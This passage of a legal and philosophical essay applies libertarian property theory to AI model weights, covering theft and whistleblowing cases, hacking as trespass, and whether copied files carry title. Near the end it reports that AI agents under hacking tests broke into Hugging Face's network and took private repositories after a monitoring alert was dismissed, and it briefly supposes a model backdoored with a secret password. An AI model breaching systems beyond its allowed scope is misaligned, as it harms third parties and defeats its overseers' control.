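The best-known American cases against AI company insiders concern secrets other than weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and the allegedly stolen material included chip blueprints. Such documents could help a competitor build the infrastructure for training a model, but they would not give it a trained model.

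In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

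Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

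An employee who cannot pay the $5 million penalty for a leak can still be imprisoned. Rothbard could accept a prison term even for a breach of confidence, because he regarded someone who discloses a secret shared on condition of silence as a thief. Kinsella denies that anyone can own information, so to justify imprisoning Ding, he would need to show that Ding stole something more than information or went beyond his permission to use Google's computers.

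xAI's case against Li is a civil suit. Li joined in February 2024 as one of the first 20 or so engineers, worked on the company's Grok model and signed the confidentiality agreement on the day he started. xAI alleges that on July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of his share money, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage, renaming and compressing them to hide what he was doing. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a certificate that he had returned everything. The complaint says that he later admitted the copying in writing, with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

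The complaint counts model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but it describes the secrets Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" relating to Grok. Outside accounts refer to source code. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says Li was accused of stealing the "entire code base". Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, says he allegedly uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. Source code can include the programs that train and run a model, but it does not include the weights that training produces.

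xAI sued on August 28 and had a temporary order five days later. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin told Li to return xAI's papers, surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days of examination, and neither use nor disclose the company's information. She also barred him from any role in generative AI at a competitor, and from discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that its information was gone from his devices and accounts. Because Li also faced a criminal investigation, she left open whether his right not to incriminate himself excused him from handing over devices and passwords.

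Few of these measures fit the title-transfer theory. Under any theory, Li had to return papers that belonged to xAI, but the devices and his labour were his own. An order about weights could be less intrusive. An engineer remembers what he learned about source code and training methods, which is a reason to keep him away from a rival for a time. He cannot memorise a trillion parameters, so once a court is sure that he has no copy of the weights, it need not restrict his work to protect them.

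An injunction helps against an employee who copies a file and waits, as Li is said to have done, but does little against one who publishes it at once. xAI noticed the copying on August 11, 17 days after it allegedly happened, during a routine review of security logs. A leaker with a fast connection could publish a two-terabyte file in an afternoon.

OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li after the order. xAI also sued OpenAI, and Judge Lin dismissed that case for good in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. The separate suit against Li was still pending at that point.

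### When a promise of secrecy loses its force

Ding and Li were accused of acting for themselves or for competitors. An engineer might instead leak because she believes her employer is hiding a danger. She could say that her promise never covered this case, or that it did but something else mattered more.

The claim that a promise of confidentiality does not cover wrongdoing has a long history in law. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a case about a firm accused of cheating its customers, an English court held that there is no duty of confidence to conceal wrongdoing. A promise theorist can explain this by arguing that a promise to help someone commit a wrong does not bind, and that silence is sometimes a way of helping. An engineer who agrees to protect "confidential information" would also be surprised to learn that she had agreed to hide test results showing that a product could kill people.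 If her promise did not cover those results, the developer has no complaint when she discloses them.

Cases where the danger is uncertain or lawful are harder to judge. A developer may have tested its model, found a risk it considers acceptable and released it without breaking any rule. An engineer who thinks the risk is too high is disputing her employer's judgement. Her promise probably covers that disagreement, since companies ask for confidentiality partly so that staff can argue frankly about such things. If she speaks out anyway, she needs to show that the danger was serious, that her evidence was good and that quieter methods had failed or would fail. Even then, she may owe the developer something for the breach.

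The title-transfer theory can be surprisingly harsh on a conscientious leaker. If her agreement makes $5 million the developer's as soon as she discloses the information, she can be ruined whatever her reasons, unless the agreement mentions them. Yet the same theory lets a careless leaker go free if he signed only a promise. In 2024, OpenAI drew heavy criticism for exit agreements that barred departing staff from disparaging the company and put their vested equity at risk if they refused to sign, and it then abandoned the terms. A forfeiture of this kind, if the employee accepted it when she received the shares, closely fits the type of contract Evers and Rothbard would enforce. They could reply that nobody can sell silence that makes her an accomplice to violence or fraud, but that would not help an engineer who wants to warn of a lawful risk.

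### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers to American trade secret law in 2016. It covers a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. The immunity does not cover disclosures to newspapers or on public websites, or reports of a danger that breaks no law. By its terms, it protects against liability under trade secret law, so an employer might still try to sue for breach of contract.

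California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the servers may not qualify. An older California law protects employees in general who report suspected violations of law.

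European law goes further and sometimes protects disclosure to the public. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It allows an employee to go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. She must also reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal the breach.

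Legal protection does not make speaking up safe. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a suit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025 after he complained repeatedly that it was neglecting safety. He says he was about to present his concerns to the company's leaders. The complaints he describes were internal, and the firing predates California's new statute.

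### Whether a warning needs the weights

An engineer who wants to prove that a model is dangerous usually has better evidence than the weights. Test results, internal messages and records of the model's behaviour show what the developer knew and when. A journalist could not learn this from the weights, or tell by reading them that the model is dangerous. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for freedom to raise concerns about risks, but accepted that they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

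Sometimes the model itself is the evidence. A developer might deny that the documents are genuine, or alter the model before an inspector arrives. If the engineer believes that someone has trained the model to obey a secret password, outside experts might need to run that exact version to confirm it. She could give a regulator a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that in practice no other file would produce. The regulator could then demand the weights and use the hash to check that the developer had handed over the right ones. If she feared that the developer would destroy them first, she might have a case for giving the regulator a copy in confidence, but she would not need to publish anything in either case.

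Publishing the weights would often defeat the purpose of an employee who leaks them because she thinks the model is dangerous. If the danger is that the model can help people make weapons or break into computers, releasing the weights makes that help available to everyone, and nobody can recall the copies.

The case for publishing is strongest when one company or government is using a powerful model to dominate everyone else. An engineer who publishes the weights so that others can have the model too is redistributing power rather than exposing a danger, and she is doing so on her own judgement. Letting each person act on their own judgement is risky even if they are all sensible. If 50 employees have access to the file and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the world would be better off with the weights public, the chance that at least one of them does so is about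 40%. An engineer who finds that none of her equally well-informed colleagues would publish has a strong reason to doubt herself, and to take her evidence to someone who can examine the model without releasing it.

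## Hackers and others who take weights without having promised anything

A hacker who copies a developer's weights from abroad never made an agreement with the developer, so he hasn't broken one. If nobody can own information, he hasn't stolen the file either. A libertarian who accepts both points can still condemn him for using the developer's computers without permission.

### Hacking as trespass

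Murray Rothbard had already analysed older kinds of spying in this way. In his Reason column *Privacy, or the "Right to Know"?*, he called bugging, burglary, wiretapping and the opening of mail "criminal invasions of private property". *Knowledge, True and False*, a Mises Daily excerpt from *The Ethics of Liberty*, explains that he recognised no right to privacy apart from property rights. In his view, a wiretapper commits a crime because he invades the property of the person he listens to, not because he learns something private.

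Kinsella extended the idea to computers. Kinsella (2010), in *Why Spam is Trespass*, collects his blog posts on junk email, spyware and worms, which are programs that spread themselves from one computer to another. The first three steps below are his, and the last two apply them to weights:

1. The owner of a computer has a right to control it, including a right to keep others from using it.
2. Sending something to a computer is a way of using it, because it causes physical changes in the machine.
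3. So the sender needs the owner's consent. Custom often implies consent, as when a neighbour knocks on the door to borrow sugar, but the owner can withdraw it with a fence, a sign or a word.
4. A developer that puts its weights behind passwords has refused consent to everyone it has not given one.
5. A hacker who gets past the passwords therefore uses the developer's computers without consent. This is trespass, even if he does it from another continent.

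By this argument, a hacker who looked around and left without copying the file would have committed the same trespass, whatever the file was worth.

American courts have been more cautious. Kinsella approves of *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions*, in which a court let an internet provider sue a company that, after repeated demands to stop, kept sending it large volumes of junk mail that burdened its equipment. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected a trespass claim over emails that neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers. Copying two terabytes may not noticeably slow a server either. But on Kinsella's principle, an uninvited use violates the owner's rights even if it leaves the machine unharmed, just as walking across someone's field is trespass even if it damages no crops.

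A hacker may also get in by deception. If he poses as a member of staff to obtain a password, the developer has consented to someone else's entry, not his. The trespass is harder to find if he tricks an honest employee into sending him the file, because only the employee touches the developer's machines, and the employee is allowed to use them. A contract-only theorist can reply that the hacker acted through the employee, much as someone who writes a worm acts through other people's computers. Kinsella accepts that treating a remote attack as trespass requires a broader theory of causation and responsibility. A theory that covers the worm's writer should also cover the hacker who deceives an employee.

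Many developers rent their servers from a cloud company, so whose property a hacker invades depends on the contract. Under the title-transfer theory, a lease can give the developer exclusive use of particular machines for a time, and with it a right against intruders, like a tenant's right in a flat. If the cloud company has merely promised a service, only the company can complain of the trespass.

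The argument may also prove too much. If the owner's consent decides what counts as trespass, a developer could let people use its chatbot only on condition that they never train a rival model on its answers. Breaking that condition would then be trespass, even though this kind of distillation doesn't take the file. *Norms of Computer Trespass*, by the law professor Orin Kerr, describes a similar disagreement among judges. Some have read American computer trespass statutes so broadly that breaking a website's terms of use is an offence, while others confine them to harmful hacking. A contract-only theorist who accepts the broad reading gives the developer much of the control over information that he wanted to deny it. To avoid this, he has to distinguish conditions on using the machine from promises about what to do later with what one learned from using it.

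### How much the hacker owes

Suppose sending data out of the developer's servers costs nine cents a gigabyte, so the hacker's copy costs the developer $180. Investigating the break-in and rebuilding the affected machines costs another $3 million. The developer was earning an extra $15 million a month because nobody else could run its model, and rivals would have caught up in six months. The hacker publishes the file at once, so the developer loses $90 million in extra earnings.

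The $180 is easy to justify, and the $3 million is nearly as easy, because the developer spent that money restoring its own property. The $90 million is harder to justify, because an honest rival could have caused the same loss and owed the developer nothing. Kinsella holds that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property, but not to its value. Rothbard similarly thought that nobody could own a reputation, because it consists of beliefs in other people's minds. A developer's exclusive position likewise consists in other people not having the weights.

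Yet it is hard to believe that the hacker owes only for the use of the servers and the repairs. Imagine a second intruder who only runs his own calculations on the same machines, using the same $180 of server time and causing the same $3 million in repairs. If the lost secret doesn't count, the two owe the same amount, even though the hacker cost the developer thirty times as much.

Kinsella seems to allow for a larger award. In the story about Jed's oil, he grants that the trespasser is liable for "harms flowing therefrom". Cooter did no damage by walking on Jed's land, so the phrase would cover very little if it didn't include Jed's lost chance to buy the plots cheaply. Kinsella says this in passing and doesn't argue for it.

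By analogy with accident law, one can argue that the developer can claim the $90 million without owning the weights. A driver who carelessly breaks a violinist's arm has to pay her the fees for the concerts she misses. She had no right to those engagements, and a better violinist could have taken them without owing her anything. But the driver violated her right in her own body, and the lost fees are part of the harm that resulted. In the same way, the break-in violated the developer's right in its servers, and the $90 million is part of the resulting harm.

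However, courts do not make wrongdoers pay for every consequence of their actions. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to fit the pens that an English statute required for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. The court refused compensation because Parliament had required the pens to prevent disease, not drowning. A hacker could similarly argue that property rights exist to prevent fights over things only one person can use at a time, so they do not guard against the loss of a secret. A contract-only theorist should answer that owners may keep people out for any reason, and that protecting secrets is one of the most common reasons for locking a door. This is a good answer, but it means accepting that property rights protect secrecy, even if only against trespassers.

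Whatever the hacker owes in principle, few hackers could pay $90 million, and one in a country that won't cooperate may pay nothing.

### Whether the hacker may run his copy

Now suppose the hacker publishes nothing and only runs the model on his own computer. Kinsella wrote in 2001 that people are free to act on what they learn unless they obtained it "illicitly or in violation of a contract". The hacker obtained the weights illicitly, so presumably he is not free to use them. But Kinsella also holds that people may do anything with their own property that doesn't invade someone else's, and running a file at home doesn't. It is unclear, then, why the earlier trespass should restrict what the hacker does with his own machine.

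A contract-only theorist can't say that the developer owns the weights, but he can say that the hacker has a duty to repair what he did. The hacker must restore the developer, as far as he can, to its position before the break-in, most obviously by first deleting the file. He and his accomplices have this duty because they broke in, not because of anything special about the weights. Ordering him to delete the file interferes with his computer, but libertarians already accept orders to pay damages, which interfere with his bank account.

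Kinsella's later writing is compatible with this answer but doesn't state it. In *Nobody Owns Bitcoin*, Kinsella (2021) applies his case against owning information to digital currency. In a note he added later, he imagines running a private currency called Hoppecoin on his own computer. Its only rule is that whoever enters the correct key can transfer a coin. One man guesses another's key and spends the other man's coin, worth about $80,000. Kinsella thinks the guesser has done nothing wrong and owes nothing, but specifies that the guesser did not get the key by trespass or break a contract. Presumably the answer would change if he had, although Kinsella does not say how.

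If money alone can discharge a duty of repair, a rich hacker could pay the developer's whole loss and keep the file, which would turn the break-in into a forced sale. That result is awkward, because a thief can't keep a stolen watch by paying what it is worth. A contract-only theorist can avoid it by requiring the hacker to delete the file first and then pay only for losses that deletion doesn't undo.

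That solution works less well once the file is public. If thousands of strangers are running the model, deleting one more copy restores almost nothing, and under the contract-only account most of those strangers may keep using it. It would be odd if the man who took the weights could do the same. One could forbid him to profit from his own wrong, or restrict him as a punishment. In a 1996 article on punishment, Kinsella argued that an aggressor cannot consistently object to force in proportion to his own. But a proportionate punishment ends, and after that he could run the model like everyone else. If the developer had a right in the weights themselves, every use would wrong the developer again. Under the contract-only account, the developer can complain only about the break-in and its consequences.

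### Photographs from the air

All this depends on the taker having used a machine or a building without consent. In March 1969, a client hired Rolfe and Gary Christopher, photographers in Beaumont, Texas, to take aerial photographs of a plant that the chemical company DuPont was building there. Parts of DuPont's secret process for making methanol were visible from above because the plant wasn't finished, and DuPont said that a skilled person could work out the rest from the photographs. The Christophers took 16 pictures, delivered them and refused to name their client. When DuPont sued, they replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and betrayed no confidence. A contract-only theorist would defend them in much the same way.

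The federal appeals court rejected that defence in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970). Judge Goldberg accepted independent research and reverse engineering as proper ways to learn a competitor's process, but he did not accept taking it from a holder who was making reasonable efforts to keep it secret. He thought it unreasonable to expect DuPont to roof over a building site at enormous expense to stop "a school boy's trick". The ruling allowed DuPont's claim to proceed, and by Goldberg's reasoning DuPont had a claim against the photographers' client as well as the photographers.

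Goldberg relied on a commentary in the *Restatement of Torts* (1939), an influential summary of American law, which distinguishes two complaints. Breaking into an office to steal a formula is wrong whether or not the law protects secrets. Eavesdropping may harm only the holder's interest in the secret, but under the *Restatement* that harm is enough to make the eavesdropper liable. A contract-only theorist agrees about the burglar but denies that an interest in a secret can support a complaint by itself.

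Goldberg's point about expense is a sensible reason for a legislature to ban aerial spying, since roofs and fences cost money and don't help make methanol. It doesn't show that the Christophers owed DuPont anything. DuPont would also save money if rivals were not allowed to hire its engineers, but it has no right to such a ban. Goldberg's appeal to commercial morality is harder to dismiss. Most people would think it underhand to hire a plane to see what a competitor is trying to hide. A contract-only theorist can agree, but he has to deny that DuPont had any right not to be spied on in this way. This counts against his theory, though perhaps not heavily, because many people also think that anyone who doesn't want to be seen should put up a roof.

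The theory also makes an inventor's rights depend, oddly, on what kind of camera is used to photograph the invention. In 2015 Alex Ander, a commenter on Kinsella's website, asked about a neighbour who stands in a public road and photographs a secret invention through the garage wall with an X-ray camera. X-rays pass through the inventor's property, so Kinsella could call them a trespass for the same reason as unwanted email. That reasoning would not cover the Christophers' camera, which only collected light that was leaving the site anyway.

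### Public servers and guessed addresses

Nobody can photograph a model's weights from a plane, so a developer is more likely to lose them without a trespass by making a mistake, such as leaving the file on a public server with no password. People who download the file use the developer's machine, but anyone may request a file from a public server by the custom of the web, so the developer has given the kind of implied consent that Kinsella describes. The developer could withdraw that consent with a clear notice, at least for people who see it before downloading.

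Kerr also thinks that permission to use a computer depends on shared norms about trespass. Because those norms are still unsettled online, he proposes that judges use a simpler test in the meantime. Access is unauthorised if the owner requires users to prove who they are and someone other than the authenticated user or his agent gets in. Under this test, downloading an unprotected file is not unauthorised access. Trade secret law might not help the developer either, because Goldberg's rule protected only holders who took reasonable precautions.

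Suppose next that the file has no password but sits at a long, unlisted web address, and someone guesses the address. Under Kerr's test he has not trespassed, because an address doesn't identify the visitor. He would be trespassing if he guessed an employee's password instead. Kinsella's verdict on the guessed Hoppecoin key doesn't excuse guessing the password, because the owner of the Hoppecoin system had agreed to accept anyone with the right key. A developer gives passwords to particular people and hasn't agreed to let anyone else use them.

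But an address that nobody could find by chance works much like a password, and a person who tries thousands of them must know that the owner doesn't want him there. American courts have not settled the matter. In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer after an associate's program collected about 114,000 email addresses from the phone company AT&T by guessing web addresses. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not need to decide whether the guessing was a crime. The contract-only account gives no precise answer either, because the answer depends on what the owner allowed, and custom is vague about that.

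### Covert recordings

In October 2026, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a hidden recorder attached to a television in an executive conference room whose meetings he had no authority to attend. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. These allegations do not include taking weights.

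If the charge is true, a contract-only theorist can easily explain what was wrong with the recording, because whoever hid the device used OpenAI's room and television without permission. A spy who stands on a public pavement with a very sensitive microphone is a harder case. He has promised nothing, and he invades nobody's property because the sound comes to him, so Rothbard's objection to wiretapping doesn't cover him.

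American constitutional law once had a similar gap. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that officers who tapped telephone lines from outside had not carried out a search, because they never entered the suspects' property. It gave up that approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. These cases concern the government, not private spies, but they show how hard it is to protect a conversation through property rights alone. Weights are less exposed to this kind of spying than conversations, because a microphone might pick up a password or a product plan, but the spy would still have to get into a computer to obtain the file.

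### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents involving leading AI companies in 2026 show that much can go wrong even when nobody takes a model's weights. In April, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few outsiders in a private chat group, including one of Anthropic's contractors, had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems.

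The report describes people using the model where it was hosted, not copying its weights, although the headline says "leaked". They took computing time. The trespass argument fits this case well, and the price of that computing time is a reasonable starting point for damages because Anthropic kept its secret.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, and other people copied it. The program runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server, so the code revealed how the assistant works but did not contain the model's weights. People who only downloaded the published code used no machine without permission. If they had not agreed to leave the code alone, a contract-only theorist would say that they did Anthropic no wrong.

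In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's own technical report, adds that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It lists no model weights among what they took. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it could claim these costs even under a narrow view of damages.

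It is less clear who committed the trespass. The author of a worm means it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says its agents were trying to complete a security test. But someone whose bulldozer rolls into a neighbour's wall should pay for the damage if he ignored a faulty brake, even if he didn't mean to cause it. OpenAI had a similar warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A contract-only theorist can therefore hold OpenAI responsible for carelessness with its own equipment without deciding whether an AI agent can trespass.

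## Whether a thief's lack of title passes to later holders

A thief who sells a stolen watch cannot make the buyer its owner, because he never owned it himself. Lawyers call this rule *nemo dat quod non habet* ("nobody gives what he does not have"). The hacker had no title to the weights, so if the rule also held for copied files, he could pass none to the poster, and the poster could pass none to the stranger. The developer would then have a claim against both the poster and the stranger, although neither of them made a promise or broke into anything.

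### Watches, drives and copies

Rothbard (1982), in *The Ethics of Liberty*, applies the rule to physical goods more strictly than the law does, and objects to legal exceptions such as the one that lets an innocent recipient keep stolen banknotes. On his view, someone who buys a stolen watch, even in good faith, must give it back when the owner turns up, and the owner owes him nothing. The buyer's complaint is against the thief who cheated him. He may keep the watch only if nobody can find the owner or an heir. Kinsella agrees that whoever holds a stolen watch may have to return it, but thinks the rule applies only to physical things.

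Both would treat a stolen drive like a stolen watch. Suppose the engineer takes a drive that belongs to the developer and sells it to the poster. The poster must give it back. If he copies the weights to his own computer first, he also uses the developer's drive without permission, which is a trespass for the same reason that hacking is. But the copy is on his own drive, which he bought honestly. When the stranger downloads the file from his server with his permission and stores it on her own drive, she never uses any physical thing that belongs to the developer.

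So if only physical things have owners, the developer has a right to get back only the drive. If the engineer had used her own drive, the poster would have had nothing to return. It is odd for the developer's right to depend on who paid for a $200 drive when the file on it cost several hundred million dollars to produce.

A developer whose weights are copied still has them, so it wants a later holder to delete her copy, not return it. The rule about stolen goods explains why an owner may recover her own watch. Explaining why a developer may have a file erased from someone else's drive requires showing that the developer owns something on that drive.

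### Rothbard's mousetrap

Rothbard thought that an inventor could own something of this kind. In his example of Brown and Green, Green owns the knowledge of Brown's secret invention only on condition that he keep it private. Rothbard treats products in the same way. If Brown sells mousetraps stamped "copyright", Green can buy one without acquiring the right to sell copies of it. Black, who has never dealt with Brown, happens to see Green's mousetrap and starts selling replicas. Rothbard held that Black violates Brown's property too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

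1. Brown owns the knowledge of how to make his mousetrap. (This premise assumes that people can own knowledge.)
2. An owner may transfer some of his rights in a thing and reserve the others.
3. Brown let Green have the mousetrap and the knowledge, but reserved the right to reproduce it.
4. Nobody can acquire a greater title than the previous holder had to give.
5. Black got the knowledge from Green's mousetrap.
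6. So Black has no right to reproduce the mousetrap, and he violates Brown's property if he does.

Rothbard's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that Black must have title to the knowledge before he may use it.

Rothbard supports reserved rights by comparing them with restrictive covenants. A builder may sell a house but keep the right to add storeys above a certain height, and later buyers get the house without that right. But the comparison doesn't support a right over copies, because the covenant limits only what later owners do with that house. It doesn't stop a neighbour from building a taller house of the same design on his own land. Brown could likewise keep a right over each mousetrap he sells, but that right wouldn't cover a replica Black makes from his own wood and wire.

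A developer could still make some use of reserved rights. Suppose it sells a cloud company drives containing the weights but keeps the right to copy from them. Anyone who copied the file from one of those drives, even someone who had signed nothing, would be using the drive in a way the cloud company could not authorize. But the reserved right would not apply to the copy once it was on another drive.

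Rothbard exempted independent inventors, so Brown would have to prove that Black had access to his mousetrap. Rothbard noted that such proof is easier for books and paintings. It would be easier still for weights, since an exact match shows copying.

This exemption also weakens a common complaint about his scheme. Kinsella (2026), in *Rothbard on Intellectual Property*, points out that the scheme would be broader than patent law, since sellers could reserve rights in trivial and obvious inventions, and that the rights would never expire. Although a perpetual right in the design of a mousetrap could burden everyone who had ever seen one, every rival would still be free to train its own model if the right covered only one file of weights.

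### Whether Black needs a title

Kinsella objects that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, and he also denies that Black needs a title at all. He argues that a person needs physical means and the knowledge of how to use them in order to act, but that only the means need owners. Black owns his wood and wire and knows how to make a mousetrap, so he may make one.

On this view, an owner may do anything with his property that does not invade someone else's, so he needs no separate "right to copy." Reason's *Ownership and Ideas*, a libertarian critique of Rothbard, gives the example of a wheelbarrow whose inventor has reserved the right to reproduce it. Under Rothbard's theory, anyone who saw the wheelbarrow would lose the freedom to shape his own wood and metal in the same way.

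Kinsella's story about Jed's oil extends this reply to information that a wrongdoer has spread. Cooter, who trespassed and then told the neighbours about the oil, had no title to what he knew. If titles to knowledge worked like titles to watches, the neighbours would have none either and would have to sell as if they had heard nothing. Kinsella adds that surveyors would have to leave the oil off their maps until Jed agreed. This objection is fair if the surveyors heard about the oil at the barbershop, but overstated if they found it themselves, since Rothbard exempts independent inventors and would presumably exempt them too.

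Kinsella's exception for people who obtained information illicitly must depend on the recipient's own conduct. If it also covered information that someone earlier in the chain had obtained illicitly, it would bind the neighbours, whose knowledge comes from a trespass. His rule therefore restrains the hacker but not a stranger who merely downloads the file.

The story is persuasive partly because the neighbours learn a fact about their own land. Jed did not put the oil there, and he has no better claim than they do to know what they are selling. Suppose instead that Jed had spent $1 million on a seismic survey and Cooter had copied the data. The neighbours load the file into a program that tells them where to drill. Kinsella's principle implies that they owe Jed nothing in either case, because they use only their own computers and land. But this is less obvious in the second case, where they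 profit from Jed's work as well as from the truth about their land, and the survey is much more like a file of weights than the barbershop gossip is.

### Two identical books

Kinsella also objects that nobody can see a reserved right. He imagines an author who sells one copy of a novel without restriction and another with the right to copy reserved. The buyers leave both on a park bench, and a passer-by who finds them cannot tell which one he may copy. Kinsella's point is that people can respect the borders of property only if they can see them. Weights raise the same problem. If a developer gave one university an unrestricted copy of a model's weights and another university a restricted copy that later leaked, the two files would be identical.

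But a stolen watch can also look just like one that was never stolen, and Kinsella accepts that its holder may have to give it back. If invisible borders ruled out reserved rights, they would also rule out the duty to return a watch bought in good faith. A buyer finds out whether a watch is stolen by asking about its history. Rothbard expected title searches and title insurance, already common for land, to spread to other goods. A developer could publish a hash of its weights so that people could check downloads against a list of stolen files, although changing a single number in the file would defeat the check.

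Kinsella could answer that the holder of the watch must give up another person's property, whereas the passer-by would have to refrain from using his own paper and ink. This is a better reply, but it no longer relies on visibility.

Another of his objections comes from Tom Palmer, who asked whether an author could lend a book and reserve the right to remember it. This is a good question for anyone who would extend reserved rights to stories and inventions, but it has little force against a developer, because nobody remembers a file of weights.

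### Recipes and files

Kinsella's claim that Black may act on what he knows fits recipes and mousetraps better than it fits weights. The stranger knows how to download a file and start a program, but she does not learn the weights. Reading a trillion of them at one per second would take her more than 31,000 years. The weights determine what her computer does, much as a part determines what a machine does, so it is a stretch to call them knowledge that guides her actions.

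Kinsella could reply that the file is a recipe for a computer. In an automatic loom, punched cards direct the threads, and the weaver need not know the pattern. It would be strange if she were free to copy the pattern by hand but wronged its designer by copying the cards with a machine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the method of copying matters in itself, but Kinsella would have to give up the appealing idea that the copier is only using her own mind.

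The remaining argument is that people may put their own drives in whatever state they like. Kinsella (2025), in *David Gordon on IP*, quotes an essay by Daniel Coleman and Manuel Lora, who argue that people who share films through illegal downloads are cooperating to alter the physical state of their own computers. The same description applies to sharing a two-terabyte file of weights, whether or not anyone knows what the file contains.

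The difference between knowledge and files also helps the developer. In the chapter that contains the mousetrap argument, Rothbard also writes that "no one can have a property right in the knowledge in someone else's head", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's claim over what Black knows. The developer can use Rothbard's argument without this problem because it claims the file on the stranger's drive and nothing in her head. It still has to show that it owns a pattern of numbers wherever the pattern appears.

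The developer might argue that it owns every copy of the weights because each one descends from its file. The common law generally gives the calf of a stolen cow to the cow's owner, even if the calf is born on an innocent buyer's farm. But a calf grows out of the cow's body, whereas a copied file consists entirely of changes to the downloader's drive. Descent proves where the copy came from, but it makes the copy the developer's property only if the developer already owned the pattern.

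If the developer did own the pattern, Rothbard's rules for stolen cars would affect derivative models. Someone who innocently buys a stolen car and fits a new radio may remove it before returning the car. If he repaired the engine instead, he cannot remove the repair, and the owner owes him nothing for it. Some methods of further training produce an adapter, a small separate file that modifies a model when it runs. The stranger could keep an adapter, just as the buyer keeps his radio. If she retrained the weights themselves, she could not separate her work from the developer's and would have to give up both.

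### David Gordon's defence of Rothbard

The libertarian philosopher David Gordon defended Rothbard's copyright by contract in a 2013 interview, which Kinsella reproduces with his own replies. Gordon rejects the charge that Rothbard's argument is circular. Even if everyone starts out free to copy whatever they like, he argues, a buyer could give up that freedom as a condition of getting a book, so the contract need not presuppose that the author owns the text.

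Gordon is right about the buyer, at least if people can bind themselves by promises. But Green can give up only his own freedom to copy. Black had the same freedom and gave up nothing. To bind him, Rothbard has to return to the claim that Brown owned the knowledge all along. Some supporters of intellectual property accept that contracts have this limit. *IP as Contract* (Kinsella 2025) quotes one of them, the law professor Adam Mossoff, who thinks contracts cannot recreate all the protection that intellectual property rights give.

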